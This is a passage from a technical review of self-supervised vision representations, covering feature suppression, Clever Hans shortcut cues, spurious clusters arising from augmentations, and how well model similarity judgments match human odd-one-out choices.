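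Later work found cases where this remedy fails. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, added a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as an extra channel. A linear probe for the photograph's class reached 29% accuracy with ordinary SimCLR but 11% with implicit feature modification, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Their method trains several encoders in turn. After each round it clusters the images by their vectors, and the next encoder gets negatives only from the same cluster as the image it is matching. The final representation joins the vectors from all the encoders, so a feature that one encoder loses is still available from another. This raised accuracy on the photographs to 87% and kept accuracy on the digits at 99%.

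The same method raised CLIP's average from 20.0% to 32.6% on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents as similar although people can easily tell them apart, such as a rabbit facing left and one facing right. But accuracy on orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Those scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each attribute probably has very few test items. The comparison was with the original CLIP, not one given the same amount of extra training, so extra training alone may account for part of the gain.

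Every representation leaves out some information, so whether a loss counts as suppression depends on what someone wants to use the representation for. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression relative to a chosen family of target features.

### Clever Hans effects in trained models

Clever Hans, a horse that people believed could do arithmetic, gave the right answers by watching for unintended gestures from the people around it. In machine learning, a "Clever Hans effect" is a correct output that rests on an irrelevant cue. Kauffmann and colleagues, whose chest X-ray result came up earlier, looked for such effects in models trained without category labels and published their work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*,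 2025).

They used a technique called BiLRP to trace why a model represents two images as similar. It takes similarity to be the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. An older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through a network and divides each number in a vector among the parts of the image that produced it. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the shares:

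$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')),$$

where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the vector for image $x$, and $\otimes$ means multiplying every share from one image by every share from the other.

For example, suppose one number is 4 for the first photograph of a truck and 3 for the second, so it adds 12 to the similarity. Suppose also that LRP assigns 3 of the 4 to a printed logo and 1 to the truck, and that in the second photograph it assigns 2 to the logo and 1 to the truck. The pair of logos then accounts for 6 of the 12 and the pair of trucks for 1. The other 5 come from pairing the logo in one photograph with the truck in the other.

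BiLRP needs no labels and no prior guess about which cue is at fault, so it can help find cues nobody suspected. Someone still has to look at the result and judge that the logo is irrelevant.

**Chest X-rays.** The COVID-19 classifier relied heavily on printed annotations, and the team's choice of data made this more likely. They merged 2,597 negative scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 342 positive and 193 negative scans from a GitHub collection. Every positive scan came from GitHub, while 94% of the negative training scans came from the NIH, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. In the test, it got all 45 NIH scans right and 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans wrong. With only 25 scans, the true error rate on negative GitHub scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

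**Trucks and fish.** The team also tested CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins matches two views of each image, but it uses a different method to stop all images from getting the same vector. All three networks had the ResNet-50 architecture, as did a fourth trained on ImageNet labels. On each network, the team fitted a linear classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

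| | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, person present | Fish, no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP had shown that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the corner. When the team added such a logo to every truck, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and 55% of its errors were other kinds of truck labelled as garbage trucks. For the other networks, the share was below 15%. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most strongly to text brought CLIP's accuracy on the images with logos back to 85.0%, without reducing it on the originals. This is good evidence that the logo caused the errors, because the team changed the images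 and the model separately and got the expected result both times.

The evidence from the fish photographs is weaker. BiLRP showed that all three models responded to the person holding the fish, CLIP mainly to the face and the other two to the body. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins respond to people because of random cropping, since a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops and helps to match them. They suggest that CLIP does so because it is trained to match images to captions, and faces often help with that. They attribute the lower accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins on photographs with people, after rebalancing the classes, to this response to people.

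But only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when a person was present. SimCLR did equally badly on photographs without people. Since its accuracy on the full set is higher than on either part, its drop must come largely from the rebalancing or some other change in the mix of classes. The errors support the original explanation somewhat better than the accuracies do. Over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were images mislabeled as one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the photographs, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

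**Factory inspection.** The last test used a simple detector that compares a product's photograph, pixel by pixel, with stored photographs of faultless products and reports a defect if even the nearest ones are far from it. The detector worked well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, but LRP showed that part of each score came from fine-grained noise all over the image. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths this noise away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

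Some of this may be due to calibration, because the scores fell for all images and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects. Blurring the images before both training and use solved most of the problem. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 under the new resizing method. With blurring, it was 0.93 under the same method.

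### Is the cause the learning method or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method. The group had already argued this for anomaly detectors, where the case is fairly strong. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of detector on the same images and found that each failed in a different way. One relied on distances to the training images, and they showed that when images have many pixels, such a detector in effect measures the distance to the average training image. On photographs of wood, ordinary grain therefore contributed more to the score than the holes that were the actual defect, and collecting more photographs of wood wouldn't change that.

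The tests on CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins don't separate the effects of training method and data. CLIP learned from captioned web images, and the other two from ImageNet. CLIP's reliance on logos could come from its objective, its data, or both, since printed text helps to match an image to a caption only if the captions contain related information.

The supervised network is a better comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins because all three learned from ImageNet photographs. It lost little accuracy in either test, and LRP showed it responding mostly to the fish. So neither the ResNet-50 architecture nor a lack of information in the photographs forces a network to rely on people instead of learning the features of fish.

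However, the supervised network had trained on labels for the kinds of fish and truck in the test, while the self-supervised networks had learned their representations without those labels. This difference probably affected the results. A network trained on ImageNet labels with the fish and trucks left out would have been a fairer baseline, but the study didn't include one. Labels also don't reliably prevent the problem, since earlier research had found supervised networks relying on the garbage-truck logo.

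In their experiments on competing features, Chen and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only the training. In one experiment, each image contained a small handwritten digit and a larger one. When the larger digit was four times as wide, a linear probe on a supervised network still identified the small digit with 99% accuracy. The accuracy was 20% for a probe on SimCLR and 17% for one on an untrained network. Labels may again explain the difference.

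The clearest evidence that the training objective matters comes from the random-number experiment, where the team also trained a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It used no labels either, but the random bits did it much less harm. A model that has to reconstruct the photograph can't get a low loss from the random number alone. Preliminary tests also found suppression in BYOL, which uses no negative examples, so dropping the negatives doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

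The data also matter, because the number of values a cue can take in the loss formula depends on the images and the augmentations. Some cues in the images are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) investigates one example, traces of JPEG compression that correlate with the labels in large general-purpose datasets.

The best test of the data's role comes from audio. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) trained a model to match sound clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89% but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice from 35% to 21%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named a vocal emotion, or a sound such as laughter, left emotion accuracy at 21%. Training on only 7,442 clips, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions,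 raised it to 51%.

Tonmoy then replaced the captions of the 29,428 clips with 16 standard descriptions of emotional tone. With the same audio and objective, accuracy on emotion rose from 22% to 31%, and the difference held in all three repetitions. The new captions are nearly category labels, and the gain was only about two points on a second benchmark with improvised speech. Still, the change is hard to attribute to anything but the data. The original captions also mentioned emotion, but they included ducks, trains and rain, so the model could match a clip to its caption from the background sounds without representing the tone of voice.

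## Spurious clusters: how augmentations decide what is grouped together

A self-supervised encoder can place a photograph of a cow in a meadow close to one of a horse in a meadow and far from one of a cow on a beach. For someone who wants to sort animals, the meadow photographs are a spurious cluster, meaning that they sit together in representation space because of a property irrelevant to the category of interest. The encoder is trained without labels that group these photographs, and contrastive training even uses them as negative examples for each other. The best explanation for their closeness starts from the views that cropping, recolouring and other augmentations can produce.

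### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe contrastive learning using a graph. Each node is a view, meaning a photograph after augmentation. The link between views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right],$$

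where $\bar{x}$ is a random photograph and $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$. The weight is therefore the probability of getting $x$ and $x'$ as the two views of one photograph.

Different photographs become connected when they can produce the same view. A tight crop of the cow in the meadow may show only grass, and so may a tight crop of the horse. That patch of grass is linked to other views of both animals, which creates a short path between the cow and the horse. Two photographs in a training set almost never produce exactly the same view, so the graph has to include every photograph that could occur.

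HaoChen and colleagues also designed a loss that makes the role of this graph explicit:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for view $x$, $x^+$ is another view of the same photograph, and $x^-$ is a view of an unrelated one. They proved that minimising this loss is equivalent to spectral clustering, a classical method that puts the link weights into a matrix, rescales them, and keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the length of the representation. The proof assumes the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum. It doesn't cover SimCLR's loss, although the two losses give similar accuracy in practice.

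Each eigenvector assigns a number to every view, and its eigenvalue measures how consistent that number is across augmentations of the same photograph. The eigenvalue is 1 if two views of a photograph always get the same number, and 0 if one view's number gives no information about the other's. Spectral contrastive learning therefore keeps the properties that augmentation changes least.

### Two animals and two backgrounds

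Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of cows on grass, horses on grass, cows on beaches and horses on beaches. To keep the graph small, we treat all views that look like they belong to the same group as one node. Augmentation sometimes makes a view look like it belongs to a different group, for instance when a crop leaves only a brown flank and a lot of grass. The table gives invented probabilities for what the second view looks like, given the first.

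| First view | Cow, grass | Horse, grass | Cow, beach | Horse, beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Horse, grass | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cow, beach | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Horse, beach | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

This matrix has four eigenvectors, each of which either splits the groups into a plus side and a minus side or puts them all on one side. Its eigenvalue is the share of view pairs that land on the same side minus the share that land on opposite sides.

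| Eigenvector | Signs, in the order above | Pairs on the same side | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | 100% | 1.00 |
| Background | + + − − | 85% | 0.70 |
| Animal | + − + − | 70% | 0.40 |
| Interaction | + − − + | 65% | 0.30 |

The constant eigenvector always comes first and doesn't distinguish any of the groups. A representation of length two can include only one more eigenvector, and the loss is lowest if that one is background. Apart from a fixed amount, the loss equals the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues left out. Leaving out animal and interaction adds $0.40^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.25$, while leaving out background and interaction adds $0.70^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.58$. An encoder that minimizes the loss therefore gives a cow and a horse on the same background identical vectors, even though all four groups are the same size.

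With length three, the representation contains both properties. The background coordinate is $\pm\sqrt{0.70}$, or about $\pm 0.84$, and the animal coordinate is about $\pm 0.63$. A cow on grass is 1.26 away from a horse on grass and 1.67 away from a cow on a beach, so an algorithm looking for two clusters would split the photographs by background. A linear probe could still separate the animals, but if its labelled examples mostly showed cows on grass and horses on beaches, it would tend to rely on background, which varies more.

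The probability of switching to the group with the same background and the other animal is $b$ (0.25 here), and the probability of switching to the group with the same animal and the other background is $c$ (0.10 here). The background eigenvalue exceeds the animal eigenvalue by $2(b-c)$, so background comes first whenever augmentation is more likely to switch the animal than the background.

### Measuring the links

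In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed a four-group case of this kind, then estimated the links between groups in standard datasets. They call the link between groups that share an irrelevant attribute but differ in class "spurious connectivity".

For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to tell the groups apart, then tested it on heavily augmented images. If augmentation makes waterbirds on water look like landbirds on water, the classifier should confuse them, so its error rate estimates how strongly augmentation links the two groups. The table gives the average error rates as percentages.

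| Dataset | Class | Irrelevant attribute | Same attribute, different class | Same class, different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond or not | Sex | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Coloured MNIST (digits) | Digit group | Colour | 31.6 | 8.3 |
| MetaShift (pets) | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 25.3 | 11.2 |

The link through the irrelevant attribute was stronger in all four datasets, though only slightly in MetaShift. These error rates probably overstate the effect of augmentation, because they include mistakes the classifier would have made on unaltered images. CLIP has trouble distinguishing the two types of bird in Waterbirds even without augmentation.

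Hamidieh and colleagues found the expected pattern when they trained encoders on these datasets with SimSiam, which matches two views of an image without negative examples. In the Waterbirds representation, a classifier distinguishing different types of bird on the same background was wrong 44.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. It was wrong only 9.4% of the time when distinguishing images of the same type of bird on different backgrounds.

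### Rebalancing the data and pruning late layers

In supervised learning, people often correct for a misleading correlation by rebalancing the training set. The four-group example suggests this may not be enough in self-supervised learning, since its groups are already balanced. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by making the groups equal in size before pretraining, either by discarding images from the large groups or by repeating images from the small ones. They always fitted the final probe on balanced labelled data, so skewed labels can't explain the results.

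They also tried their own remedy. One view goes through the encoder, and the other goes through a copy in which the smallest weights of the last few layers are set to zero. Training then makes the two outputs more similar. They reason that the late layers hold the easily learned spurious features, so training the encoder to match the altered copy will make it learn harder features as well.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The pruning column is the average over the five best pruning settings.

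| Dataset | Ordinary SimSiam | Images discarded | Images repeated | Late layers pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 (photographs with coloured lines) | 43.4 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 54.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 51.9 |

Rebalancing improved performance slightly on some datasets and hurt it badly on others. This fits the graph account, because changing how often an image appears doesn't change which views it can produce. But the drops on Coloured MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10 may have happened simply because discarding images leaves less data to learn from and repeating a few rare ones adds no variety.

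Pruning helped on four of the five datasets. Hamidieh and colleagues' headline results, which use the best setting for each dataset, are higher than those in the table. They report a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% on MetaShift, but an average accuracy of only 70.1% for the same dataset and method. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy, so the table's 60.3% is the safer figure.

The Waterbirds results show that these small encoders learned little about birds. With ordinary training, even their average accuracy was only 50.7% on this two-class task. A SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3% on the worst group with the same kind of probe. The small experiments are therefore good for studying the mechanism, but they exaggerate how much class information a widely used encoder lacks.

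### Some images are learned faster

The proportions of the data can still matter, because they affect what an encoder learns first. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, added visual noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Most images in a class got the same kind of noise, and the rest got a random kind. During training, the similarity between the vectors for an image's two views rose faster for images with the noise most common in their class.

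Zhu and colleagues attribute this to feature suppression, in which the encoder learns an easy cue, here the noise, at the expense of other features. Images that break the pattern could teach the encoder more about the objects, but they are too few to affect the loss much.

On test images with random noise, SimCLR named the object correctly 44% of the time when 95% of its training images fitted the pattern, and 23% of the time when 99.5% did. Guessing would score 10%. DINO did better, at 53% and 30%. But Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on the same skewed images as the encoders, so some of the decline may come from the probes.

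Their remedy is to sample an image more often if the encoder is slow to learn it, which doesn't require anyone to name the misleading attribute. This raised SimCLR's accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. In CelebA, it raised the share of blond men that a probe recognised as blond from 37.2% to 38.9%.

These gains are real but small, as I would expect if both mechanisms are at work, because sampling can make up for a shortage of informative images but doesn't change the augmentations. Zhu and colleagues also found that with a stronger correlation, the representation's variation was concentrated in fewer directions. Properties outside those directions are harder for a probe to use.

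### What the clusters contain

Researchers can also look for spurious clusters directly, by running a clustering algorithm on a trained representation and comparing the clusters with known attributes of the images. The usual score is purity, the share of images whose value for an attribute matches the most common value in their cluster.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and grouped its representations with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. With four clusters, purity was 96.5% for sex and 95.6% for hair colour. With eight and sixteen clusters, purity was again higher for sex, by 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively.

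The raw scores understate how much better the clusters match sex than hair colour. About 85% of CelebA's training images show people who aren't blond, and 58% show women, so putting every image into one cluster would score 85% for hair colour and 58% for sex. The four clusters remove about 70% of those errors for hair colour and 92% for sex. This shows that a network's representation can group images by an attribute even when the labels are about something else. It doesn't show what self-supervised training does by itself, because this network learned from labels.

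*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) used CLIP to cluster the images of each class separately. The clusters' purity for the irrelevant attribute was 98% on CelebA and 94% on Waterbirds. Without clustering, the group sizes alone would give 58% and 86%, so the CelebA result is much stronger evidence. The Waterbirds clusters also contain only about 33 images each, and small clusters tend to be purer by chance. Because each class was clustered separately, neither figure shows whether CLIP separates images more by the attribute than by the class.

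*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of training methods. The study used supervised and self-supervised encoders, all trained on ImageNet, to cluster images from datasets they had not seen. Mismatches between object and background affected the self-supervised encoders more than the supervised ones. But self-supervised models don't always group images by background. Takahashi and colleagues found broad object clusters in contrastive models.

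### Spurious for which task?

If an encoder divided the Waterbirds photographs perfectly by background, its two clusters would be 95% accurate for someone sorting the training photographs by type of bird. They would be only 50% accurate on the test photographs, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. For someone sorting by habitat, the same clusters would be 100% accurate on both sets.

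Nothing in the augmentation graph distinguishes these two users. The matrix in the example contains only probabilities, and the calculation doesn't use the names "animal" and "background". HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee for linear probes also applies whether the labels are birds or habitats. It bounds the probe's error by roughly $\alpha/\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a view no longer reveals the label, and $\rho$ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into many weakly connected parts. The bound is lower for whichever labels survive augmentation better.

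A cluster is therefore spurious only relative to a task, and pretraining usually happens before anyone has chosen the task. The printed annotations on chest X-rays, for example, are useless for diagnosis but would be the right cue for checking which hospital each scan came from.

The choice of augmentations favours some tasks over others, whether or not the developers intend it. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained the same model twice on the same handwritten digits, changing only the augmentations. The clusters followed the digit when the augmentations were padding, colour inversion, rotation and cropping, but followed handwriting style when they were vertical flips, rotation and cropping. Presumably a flip makes it harder to tell which digit someone wrote, while features such as stroke thickness survive. Bendidi and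 colleagues call the choice of augmentations a form of supervision. They also found that small crops helped one model recognise caterpillars but hurt its accuracy on crocodiles, with little change in overall accuracy.

Developers who know the task can change the links on purpose. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out an object, generates several new backgrounds for it, and uses two of the images as the matching pair. In the four-group example, suppose the second view gets a random background and still shows the same animal 70% of the time. The eigenvalue for animal stays at 0.40, but the one for background falls from 0.70 to zero. For the same purpose, Zaazou and Thomas train a model to map an object on many backgrounds to a single vector computed without any background. In *Correct-N-Contrast*,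 Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) pair images that share a class but seem to differ in the misleading attribute. This requires class labels.

All of these methods should help with naming birds. But the better they work, the less information about habitat remains, and a later user can't use a probe to recover what was lost. Lowe and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned self-supervised encoders on ImageNet's class labels. The encoders' clusters improved for photographs similar to ImageNet's and worsened for very different material, such as microscope images and textures.

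A general-purpose encoder would do better to keep both properties, if its representation has room for them. Whoever attaches the category then has to choose between them, and labelled examples don't always settle the choice. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on the usual Waterbirds training set, where 95% of birds appear on the matching background, gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.2%. This fell to 48.8% when every bird in the training set appeared on the matching background. The labels in that version fit the habitats as well as they fit the birds, so they contain no evidence about which one the user wants. The paper's own method adds the information that the images belong to the broader class "bird", and reached 79.7% with the same fully matched training set.

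## How closely model concepts match human concepts

Each test so far covered a single cue or boundary, such as shape against texture or waterbirds against landbirds. But people also see some concepts as more similar than others, and consider a cow closer to a horse than to a tractor. A model could sort all three correctly and still get these similarities wrong. That matters when someone gives the model a few examples and expects it to treat similar things the same way.

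### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, people see images of three different objects and pick the one least like the other two. This avoids a problem with rating similarity on a scale, where one person's 6 may be another's 4. Most of the data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, such as lions, banjos and cars. Takahashi and colleagues used its current set of judgments, from 12,340 people.

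A model has no opinion about odd ones out, so researchers derive its choice from its representation. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compute the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

The two images with the highest similarity form a pair, and the third is the model's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches a person's. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

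No model can score 100%, because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out when shown it with a cat and a dog, but opinions divide over a knife, a table and a candelabra. The dataset's creators collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the highest achievable accuracy is 67.2%, which a model would reach by always giving the most popular answer. A model that scores 60% is therefore almost four-fifths of the way from chance (33.3%) to the highest achievable score.

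Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they respond more to background colour and texture. This can happen if, for example, a model represents each image with two numbers, one for "furry mammal" and one for "sandy background", and gives the fox (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (1, 0). The fox is then closer to the starfish than to the cat, so the cat is the odd one out.

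| Closest pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Similarity if the mammal number is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Starfish and cat | Fox | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the original numbers, the fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the model picks the cat as the odd one out. A softmax over the three similarities gives probabilities of 49% for the cat, 31% for the starfish and 20% for the fox. Tripling the mammal number makes the starfish the most likely choice, at 46%. The original vectors already contained the information needed for the human answer, but the background had too much influence on the similarity.

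For this reason, Muttenthaler and colleagues report two scores for each model. The first uses the raw representation. The second uses the representation after a linear transformation, which can reweight and mix the numbers in each vector. They fit this transformation to human choices and test it on objects left out of the fitting.

### Early results

In the 2022 study, a model's ImageNet accuracy barely correlated with its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.10). Agreement depended on the training objective and the data, not on the number of parameters. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives got quite different agreement scores, while different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same. SimCLR, for example, agreed with people more often than Barlow Twins did, although Barlow Twins was more accurate on ImageNet.

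Models trained on captioned images or on very large labelled datasets did best, at 60% to 61.5% after the linear transformation. Scores varied little across image–text training sets of 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

They also looked at which concepts caused the errors. They sorted the triplets by which of 45 dimensions, taken from a set that explains human choices on THINGS, the two similar objects shared. The models represented food and animals well but did poorly on objects related to sport or royalty, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. The models may be grouping objects by appearance where people group them by function. For example, a crown doesn't look much like a throne, but people connect the two by how they are used.

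### Agreement at different levels of abstraction

An overall score can hide where models and humans disagree, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, for *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Its coarse triplets show three broadly different things, its fine triplets show three things from the same category, and its class-boundary triplets test whether a model can detect the boundary between categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after a fine-tuning method described below.

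| Type of triplet | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A vision transformer trained to classify images had the lowest coarse score, barely better than chance, yet all the supervised classifiers scored above 80% on class boundaries. They can pick out which two of three photographs show the same kind of thing, but they are poor at placing a lizard closer to a fish than to a lemon. In one classifier, the vectors for lizards lay close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This isn't very surprising, because ordinary classification training penalises a model for confusing two classes, but not for placing dissimilar classes close together.

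The fine-tuning method, AligNet, tries to repair this with human judgments. Training a large model directly on THINGS doesn't work well, because the dataset has only a few thousand images and the model overfits to them and loses earlier skills. AligNet gets around this in three steps:

1. The team freezes a SigLIP image encoder and fits a linear transformation to its vectors, so that their similarities reproduce human choices on THINGS, including how divided people were. This "teacher" scores 61.7% on held-out THINGS data.
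2. The teacher's vectors sort ImageNet photographs into clusters. The program draws triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and records the teacher's probability for each odd one out.
3. Other models, the "students", learn to reproduce these probabilities.

In the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) give the students' training loss, which amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_s(k)\log\frac{p_s(k)}{q_s(k)} + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

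For triplet $s$ in a batch of $B$, $p_s(k)$ is the teacher's probability that image $k$ is the odd one out, and $q_s(k)$ is the student's. The last term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$ to preserve what the student had already learned.

Coarse accuracy rose for every model and exceeded the agreement among people. The human figure measures how often one participant matches the majority of the others, and one person's answer is noisier than a majority, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model's judgments are more human than a person's. The fine-tuned models' uncertainty also became more human. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

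The gains on fine triplets were smaller, and the original DINO scored 62.9% before and after. This is probably partly because of how the program draws triplets, since including an image from another cluster mostly trains a student on differences between clusters, not within them.

A follow-up study gives partial evidence that the students improved because of the human judgments, and not only because they copied a strong teacher. The team picked out cases where a fine-tuned model disagreed with a baseline that lacked the human alignment, and every participant agreed more often with the fine-tuned model.

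Fine-tuning also made the representations more useful for other tasks. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 model-dataset combinations, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. One would expect these gains if fine-tuning moved a photograph of a lizard, for example, from near fruit to near other animals.

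Combining vision and language doesn't by itself solve the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on Levels as the better vision models did before fine-tuning, or slightly better, though Google has since released much stronger models. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried a similar remedy on vision-language models. For each human choice, they identified the dimension that best explained it and turned that dimension into a written reason. Their method made the models' similarity judgments more consistent with people's and kept performance on standard benchmarks competitive.

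More recent embedding models also often disagree with people. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compares multimodal models with human comparative judgments and reports agreement of 59% to 64% for images, 52% to 56% for mixed images and text, and less for text alone. The image and text figures are based on only 100 comparisons each, so each could easily be off by nine or ten points. However, the three types of item ranked in the same order for every model.

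### Similarity depends on context

All of these scores assume that two objects have one fixed similarity, but people's judgments shift with what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities pairs the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When people saw the same three images alongside a deer, they picked the canoe, presumably because the deer drew their attention to the animals.

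Born and colleagues let a context image $c$ change how the model compares the others:

$$s_{ij\mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\,\tilde{x}_j.$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the adjusted vectors for two images, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. When the context image is a deer, the matrix gives more weight to features that animals share. Using context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without it, and it helped even for models already aligned with AligNet. So part of the remaining gap between models and people comes from using the same similarity measure in every context, and better vectors can't remove that part.

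### Dimensions that models share and dimensions they don't

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which properties determine similarity in 162 vision models, which an accuracy score doesn't show. For each model, they computed the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs and broke them down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative scores, one per photograph. Scores might be high for food on one dimension and for anything red on another.

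They then asked how often each dimension turns up in other models. For every pair of models, an algorithm matches the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The universality of dimension $k$ is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models:

$$u_k = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'} \cos^2\left(w_k,\, w^{(m')}_{\pi(k)}\right),$$

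where $w_k$ is the dimension's list of scores and $w^{(m')}_{\pi(k)}$ is the list for its counterpart in model $m'$. A correction removes the agreement expected by chance.

Before this correction, a dimension would score 0.41 if its counterparts had a cosine of 0.9 in half the models and 0.1 in the other half, or if they had a cosine of 0.64 in every model. A middling score can therefore mean either that some models have a close match for the dimension or that all of them have a rough one.

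The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave an agreement of 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions therefore differ noticeably between models, which is some evidence against the suggestion that all capable models converge on one representation.

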